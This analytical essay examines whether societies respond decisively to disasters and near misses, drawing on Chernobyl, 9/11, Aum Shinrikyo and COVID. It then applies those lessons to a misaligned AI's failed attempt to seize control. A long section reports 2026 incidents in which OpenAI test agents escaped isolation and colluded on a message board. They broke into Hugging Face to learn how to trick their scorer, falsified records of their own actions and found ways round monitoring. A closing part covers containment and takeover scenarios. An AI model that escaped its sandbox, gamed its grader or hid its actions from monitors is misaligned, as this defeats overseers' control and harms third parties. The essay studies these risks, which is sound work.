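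Soviet engineers had a warning before Chernobyl. In 1983, tests on a reactor of similar design in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody corrected the fault, and it contributed to the explosion in April 1986. Soviet officials at first blamed mainly the operators, but they modified the remaining reactors. ThinkReliability's *Avoiding Nuclear Meltdowns* lists changes to the control rods, more highly enriched fuel and a faster emergency shutdown. Closing the reactors was much harder because Ukraine needed the electricity, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

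In an essay republished by Berfrois, an anthropologist observes that engineers improved their designs after each of four grave reactor accidents, from Windscale in 1957 to Fukushima in 2011. But each accident was unique and was supposed to be impossible. Correcting the last fault helps most if the next disaster would have the same cause, whereas an adversary whose first route fails can choose another.

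### Two attacks on the World Trade Center

In February 1993, terrorists bombed the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who led the plot, had hoped to topple one tower onto the other, but both stayed standing. The FBI arrested the first suspect within a week, a court convicted four men the following year, and agents caught Yousef in Pakistan in 1995. This would have been an excellent response to an ordinary crime, but it was not enough for an attack of this kind.

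The prosecutions that followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing left the wider jihadist movement largely intact. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the uncle of the bomber Ramzi Yousef, went on to plan the attacks of 11 September 2001, which destroyed both towers and killed almost 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the successful prosecutions had obscured how large the new threat was. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by withdrawing a misbehaving model without changing the training that produced it.

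The United States responded to the September 11 attacks quickly and on a large scale. American forces attacked Afghanistan within four weeks, and Congress put airport screening under federal control within ten weeks. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. The passengers of the fourth hijacked plane responded first. They learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought the hijackers. The hijackers' plan relied on passengers believing they would survive if they cooperated, and it stopped working little more than an hour after the first plane hit.

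Eighteen months after the September 11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, whose government had no part in them. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in this because some American officials already wanted to overthrow that government and used the attacks as an excuse. They think politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But opponents of a ban could also use the disaster to advance their own policies.

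### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." Most Americans had vaguely known about Soviet advances, including a long-range missile test that August, but had not worried much. Sputnik frightened them because a later satellite might carry nuclear warheads.

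Within a year of the Sputnik launch, Congress passed a law that put far more money into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. This response worked well if the problem was that Americans were falling behind in science, but racing harder against the Soviet Union probably made the danger of nuclear war worse.

Unlike the accidents, Sputnik led people to speed up their own work. They noticed the launch at once, agreed on what it meant and acted decisively. A similar response might benefit a misaligned AI, because hurried developers would build more capable successors with less time to check them.

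### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. In early 2020, governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and regulators authorised the first vaccines before the year ended. Governments have done much less to prevent another pandemic. Few have stockpiled enough protective equipment, for example, or improved the air in public buildings.

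Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists deliberately make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Before 2020, biosecurity experts already worried that a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory, as viruses had done before. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began that way, but the argument for a ban holds even if the chance is small. If there were a 1% chance that such research caused the pandemic, and the pandemic killed 20 million people, the research would have an expected toll of 200,000 deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares think that few scientists do this work and that its benefits have been negligible, so little would be lost by banning it. Yet they found in August 2025 that it continued largely unrestricted around the world. They add that the political quarrel over the pandemic may have made regulation harder.

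American policy fits this account only partly. In October 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, a few months after accidents at federal laboratories that made nobody ill. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review procedure. In May 2025, President Trump paused federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The government therefore took five years to respond to the COVID-19 pandemic with a pause, compared with a few months for the laboratory accidents. Neither pause stopped research funded by other governments.

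Many virologists also believe that the work has benefits, which a ban would sacrifice, and they disagree about which experiments the term covers. The case shows that even a huge disaster may not quickly lead to a precaution that its advocates consider obvious, particularly when people disagree about the disaster's cause. It is weaker evidence that governments would do nothing, since they did a great deal about the disease itself.

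### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, is the closest precedent for a determined adversary that keeps failing. Much of what outsiders know about its early attempts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with the group's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

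| Date | The group | The authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Attempted biological attacks at several sites, including parliament and an airport | Noticed nothing |
| Autumn 1990 | Was building weapons facilities on newly bought land | Arrested three leaders for fraud over the land, without knowing about the facilities |
| 1993 | Made more biological attacks, all of which failed | Took samples after neighbours complained of a smell, but tested them only after the 1995 attack |
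| June 1994 | Killed seven people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto | Suspected a local resident |
| November 1994 | Remained free to operate | Found traces of the same nerve gas, sarin, near the group's compound |
| February 1995 | Abducted a man in Tokyo, who died | Set a raid for 22 March |
| 20 March 1995 | Killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000 on the Tokyo subway | Raided the group two days later |

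The attacks of 1990 failed completely and went unnoticed, because apparently nobody fell ill. Even after 1995, Japanese investigators were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties. Apparently nobody questioned the leaders in detail about the biological programme until Danzig and colleagues did. According to an October 2001 article reproduced by CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, Japan had banned chemical weapons soon after the chemical attacks but still had no law against using biological ones.

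The group took the fraud arrests of 1990 as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. When no raid came, it revived the biological programme in 1992. The group had overestimated the police, who knew nothing about the weapons, and this mistake delayed its work by more than a year. The delay is good evidence for the second premise of the argument for patience, that an adversary holds back when it expects a response. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not discourage the group and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. He suggests that responding firmly to a group's lesser crimes may make greater ones less likely.

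The Matsumoto attack was obvious, but the police's chief suspect was innocent. Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman, lived next to where the attackers had parked. His wife fell unconscious, and he called the emergency services 29 minutes before any other victim did, according to The Japan Times (2014). The real targets were three judges who were about to rule on a case against the group. A 1995 report by US Senate staff, available from FAS, says that all three fell ill and the decision was delayed. The attack only partly succeeded, but it gave the group what it wanted.

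Evidence against the group soon accumulated. By August 1994, the police knew that one of the casualties was a judge in the group's case and that someone connected with the group had bought suspicious chemicals. On 16 November, 20 weeks after the attack, a police laboratory identified traces of sarin in soil from near the compound. The police raided the compound 18 weeks later.

Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation from the National Police Agency, told The Japan Times (2025), "We were completely behind." According to a review of his later book about the delay, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the military. They also wanted to use Tokyo's detectives, who had no jurisdiction until the group committed a crime in Tokyo, which it did with the abduction in February. According to Vice, the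 police were also reluctant to seem to be persecuting a religious group, as the Japanese state had done before the Second World War.

Aum Shinrikyo apparently carried out the 1995 Tokyo subway attack to divert the police from a planned raid on the group. Six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so one of them may have warned it. In 1990 the group had hidden its weapons because it expected a raid, but in 1995 it attacked for the same reason, perhaps because the police now had evidence that it couldn't remove by hiding its weapons. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down whatever it does is in a similar position.

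After the subway attack, the authorities responded decisively. Police raided the group two days later, on the date they had already planned, and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. They could act that quickly because they had spent months preparing.

Aum resembles the overconfident AIs that attack too soon more than the patient one of the treacherous turn. Bleek describes its work as often bungling, and some of its projects, such as a search for earthquake machines, were science fiction. This makes the authorities' record more discouraging, because they had five years of Aum's failures and lesser crimes to learn from, and a more competent group would have given them fewer.

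### Why people find near misses reassuring

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't, because of luck. Tinsley, who studies how organisations make decisions, finds that they often fail to learn from near misses. She blames basic psychology as well as bad leadership.

Two experiments support her. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the project manager in a story about a mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in the third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

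In the second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Both groups saw information about failures, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, according to the paper's electronic companion. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley think a near miss makes people feel safer without necessarily changing the probability they would give if asked. This would explain why telling people the correct odds may not be enough.

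A made-up example shows how large the mistake can be. An engineer thinks a spacecraft is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, each flight has a 1% chance of disaster and a 2% chance of a near miss. If it is flawed, those chances are 10% and 20%. She therefore estimates a 5.5% risk of disaster on the next flight.

| What she concludes from the last flight | Her estimate for the next flight |
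|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.5% |
| "There was no disaster" | 5.3% |
| "There was a near miss" | 9.2% |

Both descriptions of the flight are true. If she counts it as a success, she becomes slightly more confident when she should be much more worried.

Later studies found a similar effect with natural hazards. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined flooding and hurricanes, and Newswise reports that near misses made both professional risk experts and the general public less careful. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no damage. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than participants who were not told about a near miss. They had become more optimistic, but their general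 appetite for risk had not changed.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people see as a disaster they avoided, from a "vulnerable" one, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People take more precautions after the second kind. However, AIHA, an association of workplace safety specialists, points out that even these people take only about as many precautions as those who have heard of no near miss. Stressing how close the disaster came seems to remove the false reassurance without adding much caution.

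Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical situations, and behaviour in real ones may differ. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study that examined whether this false alarm led them to ignore the next storm, Fran. It found that the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

If a developer catches an AI trying to escape, it can say that its monitoring stopped the attempt, or that the AI would have escaped if it hadn't made a mistake, such as mistyping an address. Only the first description makes the company look competent, but the experiments suggest that it could leave people less careful than if they had never heard of the attempt.

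Organisations can get better at learning from near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The agency was reporting few near misses around the time the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Regulators can also decide in advance what counts as a near miss, so that the response doesn't depend on whether anybody feels alarmed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* defines a near miss at a reactor as an event that raises the risk of core damage enough for the American regulator to send an inspection team.

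### What the strong responses had in common

Societies seem to respond better to disasters and near misses when the cause is clear, few people have to act, a remedy already exists, and restraint requires little sacrifice. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Event | Clear cause? | Who had to act | Remedy | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Yes | One agency | Redesign | A 20-month delay | Cause corrected |
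| Three Mile Island | Yes | One regulator and the utilities | Training and inspection | Moderate | Cause largely corrected |
| Chernobyl | Disputed at first | One state | Modified reactors | High, if it meant closure | Design improved, reactors kept |
| 1993 bombing | The bombers, but not their network | Police and intelligence agencies | Prosecution | Low | Bombers jailed, threat survived |
| 2001 attacks | Yes | Mainly one government | Airline security and war | High | Hijacking made harder, one war misdirected |
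| COVID-19, as a warning about research | No | Governments worldwide | Limits on funding | Disputed | Late and partial |
| Matsumoto attack | Not for months | Several police forces | A raid | Danger to officers | Too late |

Sputnik doesn't fit the table because hardly anyone in power saw restraint as the remedy.

Whether the cause was clear best distinguishes the disasters that societies responded to well from those they didn't. Once people knew what had gone wrong in Apollo 1, the remedy was mostly a matter of engineering, whereas the police in Matsumoto spent months investigating the wrong man. But this is partly hindsight, since a cause looks clearer after someone has corrected it. Low cost matters less than one might expect. The United States accepted enormous costs after the September 11 attacks, when people were angry and knew whom to blame. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, limiting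 virus research would have cost very little, and governments still hesitated.

An AI's failed attempt would share some of the features that helped societies respond to earlier disasters. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each can withdraw its own. But the cause would probably be much harder to identify than a faulty valve, and giving up the next model could cost a company billions.

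All of these cases are hand-picked. Writers choose famous disasters that support a point, and others could be chosen to support a different one, such as the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals for an optimist or climate change for a pessimist. Near misses that somebody quietly corrected rarely become famous, so the record probably makes people look worse at learning from near misses than they are.

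Most of the cases also lack an adversary. A virus, for example, can't study the response to the last pandemic and plan around it. Terrorists do adapt. About three months after the September 2001 attacks, when hijacking had become much harder, al-Qaeda sent a man onto an airliner with a bomb hidden in his shoe. But neither al-Qaeda nor Aum could copy itself onto computers or help write the software that investigators used to look for it, as a misaligned AI might. The clearest successes in the table were responses to accidents, where a fault generally stays fixed once engineers have fixed it. A misaligned AI that survived a failed attempt could study the new precautions and choose a route they didn't cover.

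## How governments and companies responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the agents were trying to gain power. But the attack and several smaller incidents that year gave governments and AI companies a reason to act. Their responses are the most direct evidence so far of how people might react to an AI's failed attempt to gain power.

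### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well AI agents can attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that many of these were probably impossible.

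OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. At OpenAI's request, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

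The agents apparently attacked to cheat. Within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they had found a way to produce the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check their methods. Most of the agents already had the right answer, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

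Some of their behaviour would also be useful to an adversary with larger aims. Agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 7% of the records they examined, though the ones they found were small and obvious tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a trick that hides an action from an automated scorer may also hide it from a person reading the same record.

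Many of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong. A few refused to take part, and one reasoned that it was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents read each other's messages and mostly did the same thing, so the attack was far larger than a single reckless agent could have carried out.

None of these incidents is known to have been an attempt to take power. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the independent investigators' findings on motive broadly support it.

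But their investigation was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. The agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should answer that question and trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

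### What OpenAI missed

The behaviour had started two months earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the later security incident didn't know how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

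Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The outage was a near miss of the kind that preceded Three Mile Island. Engineers fixed the visible fault and carried on.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. After an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, OpenAI made the connection the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. OpenAI already had a system that monitors what models write while they reason, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the version it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

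### Other incidents

Other organisations had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta has also disclosed that AI agents left a testing environment and hacked another organisation, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked real targets in the same month as OpenAI's did.

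OpenAI had another failure in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That month, the Associated Press reported that the company's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

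The 2026 incidents mostly involved agents going too far in tests their developers had set up, often with some of the usual safeguards switched off. We can learn little from them about how a patient adversary would behave, but more about detection, because several companies took weeks or months to learn what their own systems had done. Senator Andy Kim later worried that many such incidents may never become public.

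### July and August: pauses and the first bills

OpenAI first stopped the tests and quarantined the research model responsible. On 18 August, it announced a pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later.

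OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in response to the attack and, separately, to the abilities of Astra, which it thought might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI might well have slowed down because of Astra even without the attack. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

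Some changes will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI now requires staff to monitor a model's written reasoning in all training and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

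On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Because the bill came so soon after the disclosure, it probably drew heavily on earlier work, so the attack may have influenced its timing more than its contents.

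The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also introduced in July, goes further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), government-licensed independent organisations would audit AI developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power is the closest to a decisive national response, since it could stop a successor as well as the model that had misbehaved.

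### September: warnings and voluntary promises

On 9 September, two more House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Their bill would ask the government's standards institute to develop ways to track and control AI agents. Three senators, including John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a separate safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said that bill had a different main motive, the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher.

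Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China.

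The next day, ten House members from both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders about what they called "these warning shots". They cited the investigation by METR and Redwood and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and urged Congress to act before a true catastrophe. They ended by saying that Congress might not get another warning. In August, OpenAI had called its own incident a warning shot "for us and for the world".

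OpenAI and these lawmakers treated the attack as a warning shot, but the president evidently did not. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to speed a separate kill-switch bill through the Senate by a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared the bill might cover search engines and software that doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

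By then, the House was about to leave for a break that lasted until after the 3 November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut".

OpenAI's second big pause began on 20 September, after its research model got onto the internet, and covered both training and internal use of its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This response was more encouraging than those in July, because the company held back a model over a fault it had found itself before release.

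The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an AI attacked both countries and each suspected the other, but it doesn't require either country to stop anything.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal and outside auditors assess safety, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company that withdrew would face no legal penalty, though it would be embarrassed and might displease the president.

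The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged them to consider making developers liable for deaths and serious damage that AI agents cause, even if nobody intended the harm. The day before the hearing, a campaign group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

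The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst argued that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters worried that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego found it hard to believe that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents operate freely. That is a good reason to doubt that China would tolerate uncontrolled agents, but China could control its agents tightly and still develop more capable ones quickly.

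Also on 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, so the attack can't have caused it.

### October to December: training resumes and Congress changes hands

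OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company let teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws, and that none of the escape routes was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

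On 22 October, METR and Redwood separately reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the repairs, so outsiders still have to rely on the company's claim.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But this figure reflects anger about electricity bills as well as fear of rogue AI. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with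 their energy costs. These votes might slow AI development a little, but they weren't meant to stop a misaligned AI.

House members from both parties also started an AI safety caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus will respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts to find the cause and inform Congress. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more reporting of incidents. Obernolte, her Republican partner, hadn't agreed to the changes.

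Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A binding rule will be much harder to get. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If every member voted, about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats to override him.

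By 4 December, none of the federal bills described here had become law, and Congress had not clearly agreed on what a final bill should contain. Its interest in AI was rising again that week, partly because of a scandal over Nvidia and the sale of advanced chips to China. State laws were the main binding rules. New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027, but the state had finished it by April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

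### What the public wanted

Opinion polls after the incidents found wide support for caution:

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. A slowdown in development seemed a good thing to 55% and a bad thing to 13%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- In a September poll by AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports.
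- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards.

It is hard to say how much of this the attack caused. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both polls had about 1,300 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. The polls also came after the researcher's resignation and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents had followed in the news.

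Most people also did not want the strongest measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. After an ambiguous attack, the public might therefore blame a person, even if the AI had acted for its own ends.

### How much the response stopped

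The table sets out the main measures. The last column is a judgement, since companies and politicians usually had several reasons to act.

| Measure | What it stopped | For how long | Legally binding? | Did the July attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of the research model | That model | At least until late August | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No | Partly |
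| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | No | Indirectly at most |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | No end date reported | No | Indirectly at most |
| White House accord | Nothing | – | No | Unclear |
| Federal bills | Nothing | – | Only if they pass | Some of them, in part |
| New York's law | Nothing yet | From January 2027 | Yes | No |
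| FTC investigation | Nothing yet | – | It could lead to binding orders | No |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing | – | No | Unclear |

An optimist can fairly call this a fast response to an event that killed nobody. A kill-switch bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI announced its pause after four weeks and published a full report after five, on the same day METR and Redwood published theirs. It gave up research time at what it called significant cost, although no law required it to. Congress took more than a year to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which people could see on television, so four and a half months without a law on AI doesn't prove that it will never act.

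A pessimist can answer that one company controlled nearly everything that stopped, and most of it soon started again. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the earlier timing model, an adversary's chance of success rises by one percentage point a month, so pauses of that length would lower that chance by less than one point. Rival developers could also keep working while OpenAI paused.

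The pessimist is right about binding rules, but OpenAI did more than pause. It had not monitored written reasoning on the July tests, and it then made monitoring compulsory for all such tests. Better monitoring could matter much more than 25 days of delay. In the earlier example of an adversary that could make up to twenty attempts, noticing one failure in ten instead of none roughly halved its chance of ever succeeding. The benefit depends on whether the monitors work, and METR and Redwood found that agents could have avoided at least some of OpenAI's monitoring.

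Quarantine may have permanently stopped the research model, provided that no copies had escaped. Its successors are in a much better position, because OpenAI soon resumed building them. An AI that was content to have a successor pursue its goals would have had far less to fear from the events of 2026, unless the changes to training also changed the successors' goals.

### If an attempt killed many people

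Governments' weak response to the attack on Hugging Face is only slight evidence that they would respond weakly to a deadly attack. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress would pass a strong law after an AI killed thousands of people. If Congress would do so, she thinks there was a 15% chance that it would also have passed such a law within a few months of the Hugging Face attack. If it wouldn't, she puts the chance at 2%. The absence of a law should then lower her estimate only from 50% to 46%, because she thought a law was unlikely in either case.

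The obstacles of 2026 might also be weaker after an attack that killed many people. Paul could block Kennedy's bill alone because of the procedure Kennedy had chosen, so his objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted. A president can dismiss a warning as a hoax more easily when there are no victims. The incidents also prompted bills that remain unfinished, so if a deadly attack opened a policy window, Congress could start from the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development instead of drafting a new proposal.

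But a deadly attack wouldn't remove every obstacle to a response. Senators who fear that China would overtake a cautious United States might fear it even more after an attack, and demand better AI for defence. The attack on Hugging Face was unusually easy to trace because OpenAI had the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning, and chose to disclose its part. If an AI killed people and destroyed the records, or if its developer expected ruinous lawsuits, investigators might need months to establish what happened.

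The events of 2026 are better evidence about companies than about governments. They suggest a developer that recognises a dangerous failure can withdraw a model within days and pause its own training within weeks, even when nobody has died. They give much less reason to expect rival companies to stop for long, and no government has yet had to force them to stop.

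## Whether a determined response could still stop the adversary

Even a government willing to do whatever it takes after a failed attempt might be unable to stop the adversary. Stopping it requires finding and removing it before it tries again, and preventing anyone from building the same system. Whether this is possible depends heavily on how far the AI has spread when the response begins.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely difficult from those in which it would be impossible. Response plans are useful only in the first case, but preparing in advance can make recovery possible, though still extremely difficult, where it otherwise would not be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, grades incidents by how badly they affect people and how hard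 the harm is to interrupt. By these measures, an attempt that killed no one could still be very serious if people could not dislodge the AI afterwards.

### Containing an AI and removing it

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from acting freely by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Neutralisation removes the AI itself. If people restore services after containing the AI but before removing it, they face roughly the same situation as before, except that the AI has learned from its failure.

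He sorts containment measures into three classes:

| Class | Typical measures | Likely harm from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a system or a single data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of networks | Severe economic damage |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production over wide areas | Catastrophic, through lost food, water and medical care |

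Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. His example of a Class 0 incident, published in May 2026, is an AI agent that spreads malware from a data centre until people notice and switch it off. The attack on Hugging Face two months later was similar, since OpenAI could stop its agents without anyone having to shut down a network.

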